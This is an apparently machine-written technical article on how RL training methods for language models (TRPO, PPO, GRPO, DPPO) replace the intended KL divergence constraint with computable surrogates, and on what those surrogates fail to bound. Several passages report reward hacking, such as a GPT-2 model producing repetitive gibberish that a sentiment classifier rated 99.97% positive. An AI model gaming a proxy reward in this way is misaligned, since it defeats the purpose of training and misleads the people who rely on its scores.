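# Surrogates for divergence constraints in model training: what they bound and what they miss

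## Divergence constraints and why training methods replace them

A divergence constraint limits how far training may move a model's probability distribution over outputs from that of an earlier model. Given a prompt and the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens. A model viewed as a distribution over outputs given an input is called a policy. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward outputs more probable, and the constraint is meant to preserve most of what the model could do before.

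Hardly any training method enforces the divergence constraint its designers write down. Nobody can compute that divergence for a model of useful size, so methods enforce a surrogate, a computable quantity or rule that stands in for the intended constraint. The surrogate may be a penalty estimated from a handful of samples, or a cap on how much a single token's probability can change. Two methods described as using "a KL constraint" can therefore limit quite different things.

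### Why hold a policy near an earlier model

Training needs a limit on divergence because the reward can be unreliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs or small sets of responses, developers fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy reward, and there is little reason to trust it on text very different from the responses the reward model learned from, which an earlier model wrote.

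In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. When they removed the penalty for diverging from the original model, the trained model wrote strings of words such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied output only made the gibberish more varied. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises without a matching rise in true quality.

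The reference policy is the fixed earlier model that the policy should stay near, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples. Movement away from it is called drift. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for penalising drift. The penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model was fitted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the second reason in statistical terms, as protection against a noisy or misspecified reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model-based reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and that for tasks without a reliable reward, reinforcement learning ran for only some hundreds of steps.

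### The reference policy and the behaviour policy

Training methods also measure distance from a much more recent model, for a different reason. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, alternates between sampling a batch of responses and taking several gradient steps on that batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the behaviour policy, the one that generated the samples. PPO corrects for this by weighting each sample by a probability ratio, the new policy's probability divided by the behaviour policy's. The correction works well only while the ratios stay near 1. For example, if the behaviour policy generates a response once in 10,000 attempts and the new policy generates it once in ten, that response should carry a weight of 1,000. But most batches will not contain it, so the estimate of how good the new policy is will usually be wrong.

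The reference policy therefore serves to limit total drift, and the behaviour policy serves to keep each update reliable. Neither can replace the other. For example, even if each update can multiply a response's probability by at most 1.2, 38 updates can raise that probability from 0.001 to nearly 1.

The training objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses both the behaviour policy and the reference policy as anchors. The model is trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores each response against others for the same prompt. The objective clips the probability ratio to the behaviour policy, and a mask drops any below-average response whose tokens have, on average, lost too much log-probability since sampling. A separate term subtracts an estimated divergence from the reference policy,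 multiplied by a penalty strength β. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in domains such as mathematics. Setting β to zero removes the reference policy from the objective, leaving the clip and the mask, which restrain only how quickly the policy changes.

The recent anchor may serve to control how fast the policy changes. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) disputes the usual argument that an update cannot be trusted far from the policy that collected the data. It splits PPO's "old" policy into the behaviour policy, which the ratio correction needs, and a "proximal" policy, which can be any recent version and only slows the update. When trained on deliberately stale data in 16 video-game environments, ordinary PPO performed worse with even slight staleness. The split version lost little until the data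 were about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 steps of play. For controlling the size of an update, the anchor's age is therefore what matters, whether or not the anchor collected the data. Most implementations use one snapshot for both purposes, so this distinction is seldom visible.

The two anchors are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. "Trust region" originally meant the region around the recent policy where an update is dependable, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the penalty towards the supervised model "the trust region of RLHF". The same formula can also use either anchor. In the GRPO baseline of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the penalty measures divergence from the snapshot that generated the samples, because the experiments start from scratch and have no reference model. When rewards were sparse, removing the penalty made training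 collapse. This is good evidence for limiting updates, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would have limited drift over a long run.

### Measures of divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over outputs y,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

the average of the log-probability ratio over outputs drawn from p. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Write π for the trained policy and ρ for the reference policy. Reverse KL is KL(π‖ρ), an average over the trained policy's own outputs; forward KL is KL(ρ‖π), an average over the reference policy's.

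Suppose there are only two possible responses, and ρ gives each a probability of 0.5 while π gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Reverse KL is 0.9·log 1.8 + 0.1·log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, and forward KL is about 0.51. The gap can be far larger. If π gives probability 0.1 to a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under ρ, reverse KL is about 1.06 nats, but forward KL is only about 0.11 because samples from ρ almost never include that response. If π instead gives zero probability to a response that has probability 0.5 under ρ, reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, but forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL is therefore more sensitive to new responses, and forward KL to lost ones.

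Total variation is the probability mass that one must move to turn one distribution into the other, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the two-response example it is 0.4. The probability of any event, such as "the response contains an insult", differs between the two policies by at most the total variation.

By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), with KL taken in either direction. In the example, 0.4 is below √(0.37/2) ≈ 0.43. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, note that the bound is loose when two distributions differ on only a few tokens. The bound is also uninformative once KL reaches 2 nats, because it then allows a total variation of 1, the maximum. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted their penalty to reach a KL of 6 nats on one writing task and 10 on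 another, for continuations of 24 tokens. At these distances, Pinsker's inequality does not limit how often any particular behaviour occurs.

For text, KL can also be measured at the token level, comparing next-token distributions in one context, or at the sequence level, comparing distributions over whole responses. By the chain rule, sequence-level KL is the sum over positions of the expected token-level KL, with contexts drawn from the first distribution in the KL. For example, suppose responses have two tokens and the first has the probabilities above, contributing 0.37 nats. If the first token is A, the policies give the second token the same distribution; if it is B, the reverse KL between their second-token distributions is 2 nats. The trained policy writes B a tenth of the time, so the reverse KL of the whole response is 0.37 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.57 nats. Averaging over the reference policy's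 contexts, where B appears half the time, would give 1.37 nats, which is not the reverse KL.

Finally, applying the same procedure to the outputs of both distributions cannot increase their KL or total variation (the data-processing inequality). Suppose ρ gives four responses probability 0.25 each and π gives them 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, for a reverse KL of 0.19 nats. If the first two responses are in English and the others in French, both policies split evenly between the languages, so the KL between their language distributions is zero. A limit on the divergence between the full distributions therefore also applies to any summary of the outputs, but a small divergence in a summary does not imply a small divergence between the full distributions.

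### The KL-regularised objective and its solution

Most methods for language models start from one objective. For each prompt, choose π to maximise

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖ρ),

where r is the proxy reward and the expectation runs over the policy's own responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this form to work on optimal control from the 2000s. With β = 0 it reduces to plain reward maximisation and the reference policy plays no part.

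The objective has an exact solution. Define a distribution q by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

q(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting ρ(y) = Z · q(y) · exp(−r(y)/β) turns the objective into β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals q. So the best policy is the reference policy, tilted towards high reward.

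Because the tilt is exponential, the optimal policy is sensitive to β. Suppose the reference policy writes some odd response 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for everything else. The optimal policy writes it 2.7% of the time at β = 1, about 60% at β = 0.2, and about 99.6% at β = 0.1, where the reverse KL is 4.6 nats. These figures are the same whether or not the odd response is any good. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. In its experiments on a small model, raising β kept KL down but reduced exploration.

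The solution also shows what happens when the reference policy is periodically replaced with the latest policy, as in some recent methods. After one round the optimum is ρ · exp(r/β), up to normalisation. Taking that as the new reference gives ρ · exp(2r/β) after the second round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the general result that the optimum after i rounds is the same as the optimum under a penalty of β/i towards the original reference. In the example, ten rounds at β = 1 end at 99.6%. No single round moves the policy by more than 0.13 nats, so a log that recorded only the KL to the current reference would show small values throughout, even though the policy ends 4.6 nats from the starting model.

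There is still a serious case for resets. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting model finds a best response with probability at least 1/6. Basic policy-gradient training with a fixed reference can push that probability to nearly zero while average reward rises, and recovery then takes exponentially many steps. The proof covers every penalty strength and assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause. Repeated resets avoid this problem because each round can use a strong penalty while the rounds together can still move the policy far from the starting model. However, the paper aims to maximize the given reward, which is what the reference policy was meant to prevent when the reward is a flawed proxy. The effect of resets is also not fully captured by β/i. In the experiments of *Gradient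 Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lowering β alone did not match the results of resets, so the path that training takes matters as well as the optimum.

### Why the exact quantities are out of reach

Computing q directly from its formula is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible response. The GPT-2 model of Ziegler and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 24-token continuation has 50,257²⁴ possible forms, or about 7 × 10¹¹². For the 75-token summaries in the same work, the number exceeds 10³⁵². Exact sequence-level KL needs a sum of the same size, which is why *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) calls it intractable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that nobody finds the best policy of a large language model by enumerating responses.

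Sampling avoids part of the problem. Both models give exact log-probabilities for any given response, so the average log ratio over a batch of the policy's responses estimates reverse KL. But sampling cannot supply a maximum over all contexts, which the classical guarantee of improvement at every update requires. Sampling also estimates the optimum poorly when the divergence is large. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β), but had to abandon this method at larger divergences. At 10 nats, the optimal policy's responses are (in geometric mean) about 22,000 times less likely under the reference policy than under the optimal one, so samples from the reference seldom include one. A trained policy may also differ from the optimal policy that the formula describes. Where Ziegler and colleagues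 could make the comparison, their policies fell well short of the optimum after two million training episodes, though longer training closed most of the gap.

KL is harder to compute for image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps. The probabilities of each step and of a complete denoising path are available, but the probability of the final image is not, because computing it would require integrating over the countless paths that end at that image. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, explain that practitioners therefore either leave KL out or replace endpoint KL, the divergence between final images, with path KL, the divergence between whole denoising paths. The final image is a function of the path, so by the data-processing inequality path KL is never smaller than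 endpoint KL. Limiting path KL also limits endpoint KL, but the gap between them can be large. For example, two models that produce the same distribution of images by different paths have zero endpoint KL but positive path KL.

### Five questions about a surrogate

What a surrogate limits depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Which distributions does it compare? The candidates include the reference policy, the behaviour policy and a reference that moves during training. The comparison may also concern single tokens or whole responses, denoising paths or final images.

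2. Does it limit a maximum or an average, and over whose samples? Li and colleagues give a two-line proof that the difference matters. Let two policies disagree by 1 nat in one context and agree everywhere else. If that context arises with probability p, the sequence-level KL is p, which can be as small as one likes while the maximum stays at 1. An average taken over ordinary prompts can thus miss a large change in a rare situation.

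3. In which direction does the divergence run? The penalty form of PPO that Hilton and colleagues analyse uses KL from the old policy to the new one, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the new policy's outputs. As the one-in-a-million example showed, the two can differ tenfold on the same pair of policies.

4. Is it a hard limit, a penalty, a gradient mask or nothing at all? A penalty sets a price and leaves the final distance open. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, and for some experiments they added a controller that nudged β up or down, by at most 2% at a time, to reach a chosen target. A mask is weaker still, since deleting some samples from an update does nothing to bring back a policy that has already moved.

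5. Does the gradient match the reported value? Training follows the gradient, and the number on the dashboard may come from a formula whose gradient does something else. Shah and colleagues analyse a common estimator that is correct on average as a measurement of KL and yet, when placed directly in the loss, contributes a gradient that averages to zero.

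## Trust-region policy optimisation: from the worst state to an average

PPO descends from trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), whose derivation starts from a theorem about the divergence between a new policy and the behaviour policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved the theorem in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, then replaced most of its parts to get a practical algorithm. They gave reasons for the main replacements, so TRPO is a useful example of how an intended constraint becomes a surrogate.

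The theorem concerns agents, such as simulated robots, that draw an action from a policy in each state, collect a reward and move to another state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. A policy's return J is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1.

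### The improvement theorem

Here π is the new policy and μ is the behaviour policy. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return μ would earn from state s by taking action a first instead of acting as usual. Kakade and Langford showed that the difference in expected return, J(π) − J(μ), equals the expected discounted sum of the advantages of π's actions over the states π visits.

Nobody knows which states π will visit before running it. The surrogate gain L(π) therefore keeps π's actions but uses the states that μ visits. (L stands in for the gain in reward, and has nothing to do with the surrogate for the divergence constraint.) The theorem limits the error from using the wrong states:

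J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − C · D_max, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here D_max is the largest KL(μ‖π) between the two policies' action distributions in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

The proof runs the two policies side by side with shared random numbers, so that in every state they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the largest total variation in any state. Until they first disagree, they are in the same state, and L accounts correctly for that first disagreement. An error needs at least two disagreements, so it scales with α². At step t, the probability of an earlier disagreement is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, and the average advantage of π's actions in any state is at most 2αε in size. The error at step t is therefore at most 4αε(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ). The discounted errors sum to at most 4εγα²/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects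 the number of steps that matter, and the other the number of earlier chances to disagree. A loose form of Pinsker's inequality, α² ≤ D_max, completes the proof.

The right-hand side of the theorem is zero when π = μ, so its maximum is at least zero, and a policy that attains this maximum has a true return at least as high as μ's. Repeating this maximisation gives a sequence of policies whose return never falls, which is the monotonic improvement guarantee. The guarantee assumes exact advantages and applies only to the reward used in training, even if that reward is a flawed proxy.

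The penalty is far too large to use. At γ = 0.99, the value in Schulman and colleagues' experiments, C is 39,600ε, so a divergence of 0.01 nats in the worst state gives a penalty of 396ε. But Pinsker's inequality implies that such a change moves at most about 7% of the probability mass in any state, which limits L to about 14ε. The theorem can certify an improvement only if D_max is below about 0.000013 nats. Language-model training usually sets γ = 1, which makes C infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives versions of the bound in which response length replaces 1/(1 − γ).

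### Replacing the maximum with a mean

TRPO replaces D_max with the mean KL over the states that μ visits. Limiting the maximum imposes a separate constraint on every state, which Schulman and colleagues considered impractical to solve.

A limit on the mean does not limit the maximum. The one-context example from Li and colleagues, with its maximum fixed at 1 nat, rules out any bound on the maximum that vanishes with the mean, but it leaves open a constant bound, such as 1 nat. A small extension rules out constant bounds too. If the policies differ by M nats in a context of probability m/M and agree everywhere else, the mean is (m/M) × M = m and the maximum is M. This holds for any mean m and any larger number M, however large.

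For example, under a mean limit of 0.01 nats, the policy can change by 10 nats in a state that comes up once in 1,000 steps. That is enough to cut the probability of one of two equally likely actions from one half to about one in two billion.

How much this matters depends on what the limit is supposed to protect. A rare state contributes little to average return, and several results show that a mean is enough to limit the loss of return. For language models, Qi and colleagues prove that

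J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 4ξ · D_mean,

where ξ is the largest absolute reward and D_mean is the expected sum of token-level total variation over a response from μ. No maximum over contexts appears. However, L itself can never exceed 2ξ · D_mean, because the average of |ratio − 1| in a context is twice the total variation there. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, so this bound can cap a loss but can never certify a gain.

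For discounted tasks, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proves that an update with mean KL of at most δ, and with L no lower than zero, can reduce the return by at most √(2δ) · γε′/(1 − γ)². Here ε′ is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, of π's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the cap is 1,400ε′. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, returns cannot exceed 100, so the cap is informative only when ε′ is below about 0.07. Because ε′ is a maximum over states, the bound still depends on the worst state. The analysis in *Model-Free Trajectory-based Policy Optimization with Monotonic Improvement* (2016), which also replaces the maximum KL with an expected one, contains a similar maximum.

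Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, obtain a bound that uses the average of squared total variation, but it requires a coverage condition. The condition concerns a process that follows μ for a while, takes one action from among those on which the policies differ, and then follows π. This process must never visit a state vastly more often than μ does. If it can reach a state that μ never visits, the constant in the bound is infinite. An average can therefore replace the maximum when μ already covers the states that matter, but coverage is thin at rare states.

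None of these results limits the change in behaviour in a particular rare state. This is a weakness for a language model, because a kind of prompt that makes up a thousandth of the training data may be much more common once the model is deployed.

Schulman and colleagues compared limiting the mean divergence across states with limiting the maximum only on cart-pole, where a six-parameter policy balances a pole on a moving cart, because the maximum was intractable elsewhere. The policy learned somewhat more slowly under the maximum, and they concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. This is weak evidence that the same holds for large networks with many rare states.

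### The other replacements

TRPO also replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. It maximises L subject to a mean KL of at most δ, with δ = 0.01 throughout the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues wanted larger steps than C allows, and found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably. In their tests, TRPO learned to make a simulated hopper and a simulated walker move forward. The natural policy gradient, an older method that amounts to a fixed penalty, learned neither task, even with the best of several step sizes. However, the fixed limit loses the theorem's guarantee, because nothing ensures that L exceeds C · D_max. In practice δ is tuned. A search in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) settled on 0.04, 0.07 and 0.13 for three simulated robots.

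Under a penalty, the step shrinks as the gradient of L shrinks. A fixed limit also removes this restraint, because TRPO first scales every step to reach the limit, however weak or noisy the gradient is.

The next replacement is a quadratic approximation to the KL. KL is zero when the parameters have not changed and can never be negative, so for a small parameter change Δ the leading term is

mean KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

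where F, the Fisher information matrix, holds the second derivatives of the mean KL. If g is the gradient of L, the best direction s solves Fs = g, and a step of length √(2δ/sᵀFs) along s puts the approximate KL exactly at δ. For the Atari games in the original paper, the network had 33,500 parameters, so F would have had more than a billion entries. TRPO avoids building it by using the conjugate gradient algorithm, which needs only products of F with vectors. Ten iterations were enough, and Schulman and colleagues computed the products on a tenth of the data to save time.

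The second-order approximation to the KL can be badly wrong for rare actions. Suppose a policy takes some action with probability 0.001, the parameter is the log-odds of that action, and the KL limit is 0.01 nats. A step whose approximate KL equals the limit raises the probability to about 8%, and its exact KL is 0.079 nats, nearly eight times the limit. The approximation also gives the same value for KL(μ‖π) and KL(π‖μ), because the two agree to second order.

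TRPO then replaces expectations with averages over a batch. It can compute the KL over all actions in each sampled state, so sampling error in the KL comes only from the choice of states, but that error can still hide a policy change completely. The original robot experiments used 50,000 to a million simulation steps per update, but Ilyas and colleagues describe about 2,000 as standard in later implementations. If a state has probability one in 10,000, a batch of 2,048 independent draws misses it 81% of the time, and the measured KL then omits any policy change there. Successive states in one run are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller.

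Sampling distorts L even more. Ilyas and colleagues compared gradients from batches of the usual size with a gradient from ten million state-action pairs and found that they agreed poorly, with a correlation that was sometimes zero or negative. Late in training, a step that raised L often lowered the true reward. With far larger batches, TRPO's L matched the true reward much better, which suggests that sampling was the main cause. An update can therefore stay inside the KL limit and still make the policy worse.

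The last stage is a line search. TRPO computes the actual KL on the sampled states at the proposed parameters, and shortens the step until this KL is within δ and the sampled L has improved. In the log-odds example, it would reject the step to 8% and try a smaller one. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, TRPO occasionally took large steps that wrecked the policy. The line search corrects the error of the quadratic approximation, but it still tests only the mean KL over the sampled states and cannot detect changes in states missing from the batch.

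### How small updates add up

TRPO measures each update from the latest policy, so the allowance starts afresh every time. Suppose that in some state the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, and training changes only the mean. If two such distributions have means a distance d apart, the KL between them is d²/(2σ²). An update of δ nats therefore moves the mean by σ√(2δ). After K updates in the same direction the mean has moved K times as far, and because KL grows with the square of the distance,

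total KL = K²δ.

With δ = 0.01, one update moves the mean by 0.14σ. A hundred updates can move it by 14σ, which is a KL divergence of 100 nats from the starting policy.

This is the largest divergence that 100 such updates can produce. If each update moved the mean at right angles to all the earlier moves, the squared distances would add up and the total would be Kδ, or 1 nat. If the updates alternated between two opposite directions, the total would be zero. The training log would show 0.01 nats at every update in all three cases, so only a direct comparison with the starting policy can distinguish them.

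The original robot experiments ran for 200 updates, enough to reach 400 nats in this model. Guaranteeing a total of at most 10 nats would require a δ of 0.00025, which is 40 times smaller than the value they used. Total variation gives no better guarantee, because Pinsker's inequality allows each update of 0.01 nats to move up to 7% of the probability mass. By the fifteenth update, the combined limit exceeds 1 and no longer rules out any change.

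This suits TRPO's purpose, because its policies start out untrained and must change enormously to be any use.

### The evidence from control tasks

The main reply to these objections is that TRPO works in practice. Schulman and colleagues report that it found the best solutions of any method they tried on simulated swimming, hopping and walking tasks, and that returns tended to rise steadily despite the approximations.

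In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained TRPO on a simulated humanoid with a mean-KL limit of 0.07 and measured the divergence between successive policies every 25 steps. TRPO kept the mean KL within the limit, and measurements on state-action pairs held out from the update were similar. The limit therefore held for the states the agent usually visited, not only for those in the update batch.

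In the same experiments, the largest probability ratios fell outside PPO's clipping range under both TRPO and PPO. This can happen even when the KL limit is met, because TRPO's KL is an average over μ's actions and gives little weight to an action that μ almost never takes. Under a limit of 0.01 nats, an action's probability can rise from one in a million to nearly 1%, a ratio of almost 10,000. This would be true even if TRPO enforced its limit in every state.

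High scores are weaker evidence for the trust region than they appear. Engstrom and colleagues found that implementation details, such as reward scaling and the learning-rate schedule, affected final reward more than the choice between TRPO's update and PPO's. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) multiplied finished PPO updates by a tuned factor other than 1. Scores improved by 5–10% on two of three suites of tasks, so the point where PPO stops an update is not always the best one. Harmful updates are also easier to detect in control tasks than in RLHF. When the reward is the distance a robot walks, a harmful update usually lowers the score, whereas a reward model may score the same kind of damage as an improvement.

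Qi and colleagues note that TRPO's second-order step is also hard to scale to large language models. PPO avoids this step by clipping the probability ratios of sampled actions.

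## Ratio clipping: a rule on sampled tokens in place of a limit on the distribution

PPO, which dates from 2017, drops TRPO's divergence constraint and changes the objective instead. As before, μ is the behaviour policy and π is the policy being trained. For a token a sampled in context s, the probability ratio is r = π(a|s)/μ(a|s), and A is the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average over sampled tokens of

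min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

### The clipped objective as a gradient mask

The formula is easier to follow through its gradient. Each sampled token contributes either the ordinary policy gradient, r·A·∇log π(a|s), or nothing.

| Advantage | Ratio | Gradient from this token |
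|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 + ε | Zero |
| Positive | At or below 1 + ε | Ordinary |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε | Zero |
| Negative | At or above 1 − ε | Ordinary |

PPO stops rewarding an increase in a good token's probability once that probability has risen by 20%, and a decrease in a bad token's probability once it has fallen by 20%. Updates on other samples can also move a ratio out of this range in the wrong direction, for example by cutting a good token's ratio to 0.5. In that case, the "min" in the formula preserves the token's gradient, which pushes the ratio back up. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that training without the "min" failed on every simulated-robot task tried.

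The mask takes effect only after a ratio has left the range. Just after sampling, every ratio is 1, apart from numerical error, so the mask does not limit the first gradient step on a batch, however large that step is. Many language-model runs also use each response only once. In the larger runs in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), training splits each batch into eight parts and takes one gradient step on each. The mask is applied to responses in the first part while their ratios are still close to 1, and those ratios are not checked again after the other seven steps.

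### No barrier at the edge of the range

A token's ratio can keep changing after its own gradient becomes zero, because all tokens share the network's parameters. Suppose two rare tokens with positive advantages, in different contexts, have ratios e^(2θ) and e^θ, where θ is a shared parameter. When the first ratio reaches the clipping limit of 1.2, that token stops contributing to the gradient. The second ratio is still only 1.095, so its gradient keeps raising θ. By the time the second ratio reaches 1.2, the first is 1.44.

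Momentum has a similar effect, since most optimisers keep applying part of the earlier gradients. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, each step after the gradient vanishes is nine-tenths the size of the one before, and together these steps can equal nine more full-size steps.

The clipped objective does nothing to bring a ratio back once it has moved beyond the clipping range. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, points out that the objective is flat there. For a token with positive advantage, a ratio of 12 scores the same as a ratio of 1.2, so a policy that maximises the objective may lie far outside the intended region.

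Wang and colleagues prove a general version of the argument. If the gradient of the whole objective points in a direction that moves a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range, any small enough step along it will do so. In a million samples from their tasks, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. With ε = 0.2, the largest ratio exceeded 4 on nearly every task. On three of the six simulated-robot tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the clipping range at the end of an update.

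Ratios can leave the clipping range even when the range is narrow and the learning rate falls during training. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train a policy for a simulated four-legged robot. They set ε = 0.1, which worked best on that task, and steadily reduced the learning rate to zero. Ratios still ran from about 0.007 to 4.48, although the nominal range was 0.9 to 1.1, and they spread further with more passes over each batch.

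These figures come from small networks on control tasks and do not indicate typical ratios in a language model trained with a learning rate of one in a million. The mechanism behind them, however, applies to any network with shared parameters. In response, Wang and colleagues replaced the ratio test with a test of the KL divergence in the sampled state and added a "rollback", a penalty that pulls the policy back once it has gone too far. On the walking task, the combined method reached a set score in 244,000 steps, against 454,000 for PPO, and its average reward late in training was about 25% higher. On the swimming task, it did slightly worse than PPO.

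Sun and colleagues removed clipping. Their method tracks the average of |r − 1| over sampled actions and stops training on a batch when that average exceeds 0.25. It beat PPO on most of their control tasks and kept the ratios within a much narrower range. Recent work on language models has mostly built on the ideas of Wang and colleagues, first by changing the quantity that the mask tests and then by replacing the mask with a pull.

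### One sample of an average

Even if every sampled ratio stayed inside the range, PPO would not be limiting the divergence between the two policies. Dividing and multiplying each absolute difference in total variation by μ(a|s) turns the sum into an average over tokens drawn from μ:

total variation = ½ · E[ |r − 1| ].

If every token in the vocabulary had a ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, total variation would be at most ε/2, or 0.1 at the usual ε of 0.2. But PPO checks only the sampled token's ratio. Qi and colleagues describe the clipping test as applying the limit to a single-sample estimate of the ratio's average distance from 1.

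The estimate is correct on average but can be useless for any one sampled token. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, and all other tokens shrink in proportion. Total variation is 0.0099. In 9,999 draws out of 10,000, the sampled token is one of the others and |r − 1| is 0.0099. In the remaining draw, |r − 1| is 99. That rare draw contributes half of the mean of |r − 1|, and the standard deviation of |r − 1| is about 50 times its mean. In a classical control task with a few actions, repeated visits to similar states can average out this noise. In a language model, most contexts beyond the first few tokens of a response occur only once in a batch, so their noise is not averaged out this way.

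The ratio for a single sampled token can also be unaffected by a change elsewhere in the distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, KL(μ‖π) can be infinite while the sampled ratio stays in range. For example, μ might give three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while π gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the first token is sampled, its ratio is exactly 1. But KL(μ‖π) is infinite because π gives the third token zero probability, and total variation is 0.2.

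The test is also biased in a predictable way, because a ratio depends so heavily on the token's starting probability. Qi and colleagues compare two changes:

- A rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far outside the range, so PPO removes its gradient. The change in this token's probability is 0.0099.
- A dominant token falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is about 0.808, just inside the range at ε = 0.2, so PPO keeps its gradient. The change is 0.19, about 19 times as much probability mass.

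The range allows a token's probability to change by up to ε times its old value. At a factor of 1.2 per update, the rare token would need 26 updates to reach 0.01. The upper limit never applies to a token that starts above 0.83, because reaching that limit would require a probability above 1.

DAPO, a widely used 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28, which reduces the 26 updates to 19. CISPO, another recent variant, keeps every token's gradient and caps only the weight that multiplies it. Because it has no mask, it avoids the bias against rare tokens that the mask causes.

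Experiments suggest that the bias slows learning. When Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, the tokens that lost their gradient mostly had probabilities below 0.15. Removing both clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made learning substantially faster and worked better than removing either limit alone. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit gave a fast start, but performance later fell as the model's outputs lost variety.

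Qi and colleagues also list the tokens that clipping affected most often in a 4-billion-parameter model, and note that many are digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". This is weaker evidence that clipping obstructs reasoning in particular. The lists also include "the", "to" and "in", and they are not compared with how often each token occurs, so they may largely reflect which tokens are common in mathematical text.

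### Masks that test a divergence

Qi and colleagues' method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), keeps the one-sided structure of PPO's mask but changes the test. It removes a token's gradient when the token's ratio has already moved in the direction its advantage favours and an estimate D of the divergence between μ and π in that context exceeds a threshold δ. Storing both policies' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position would take too much memory, so DPPO computes D in one of two ways that need less.

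The binary version merges all tokens except the sampled one into a single category. Total variation then reduces to |π(a|s) − μ(a|s)|, which needs only the two probabilities that PPO already uses. The binary KL is

μ log(μ/π) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ)/(1 − π) ),

with μ and π standing for the two probabilities of the sampled token. The top-K version keeps separate categories for the K most probable tokens under μ and for the sampled token, and merges the rest. The experiments use K = 20, the most that the sampling software could return.

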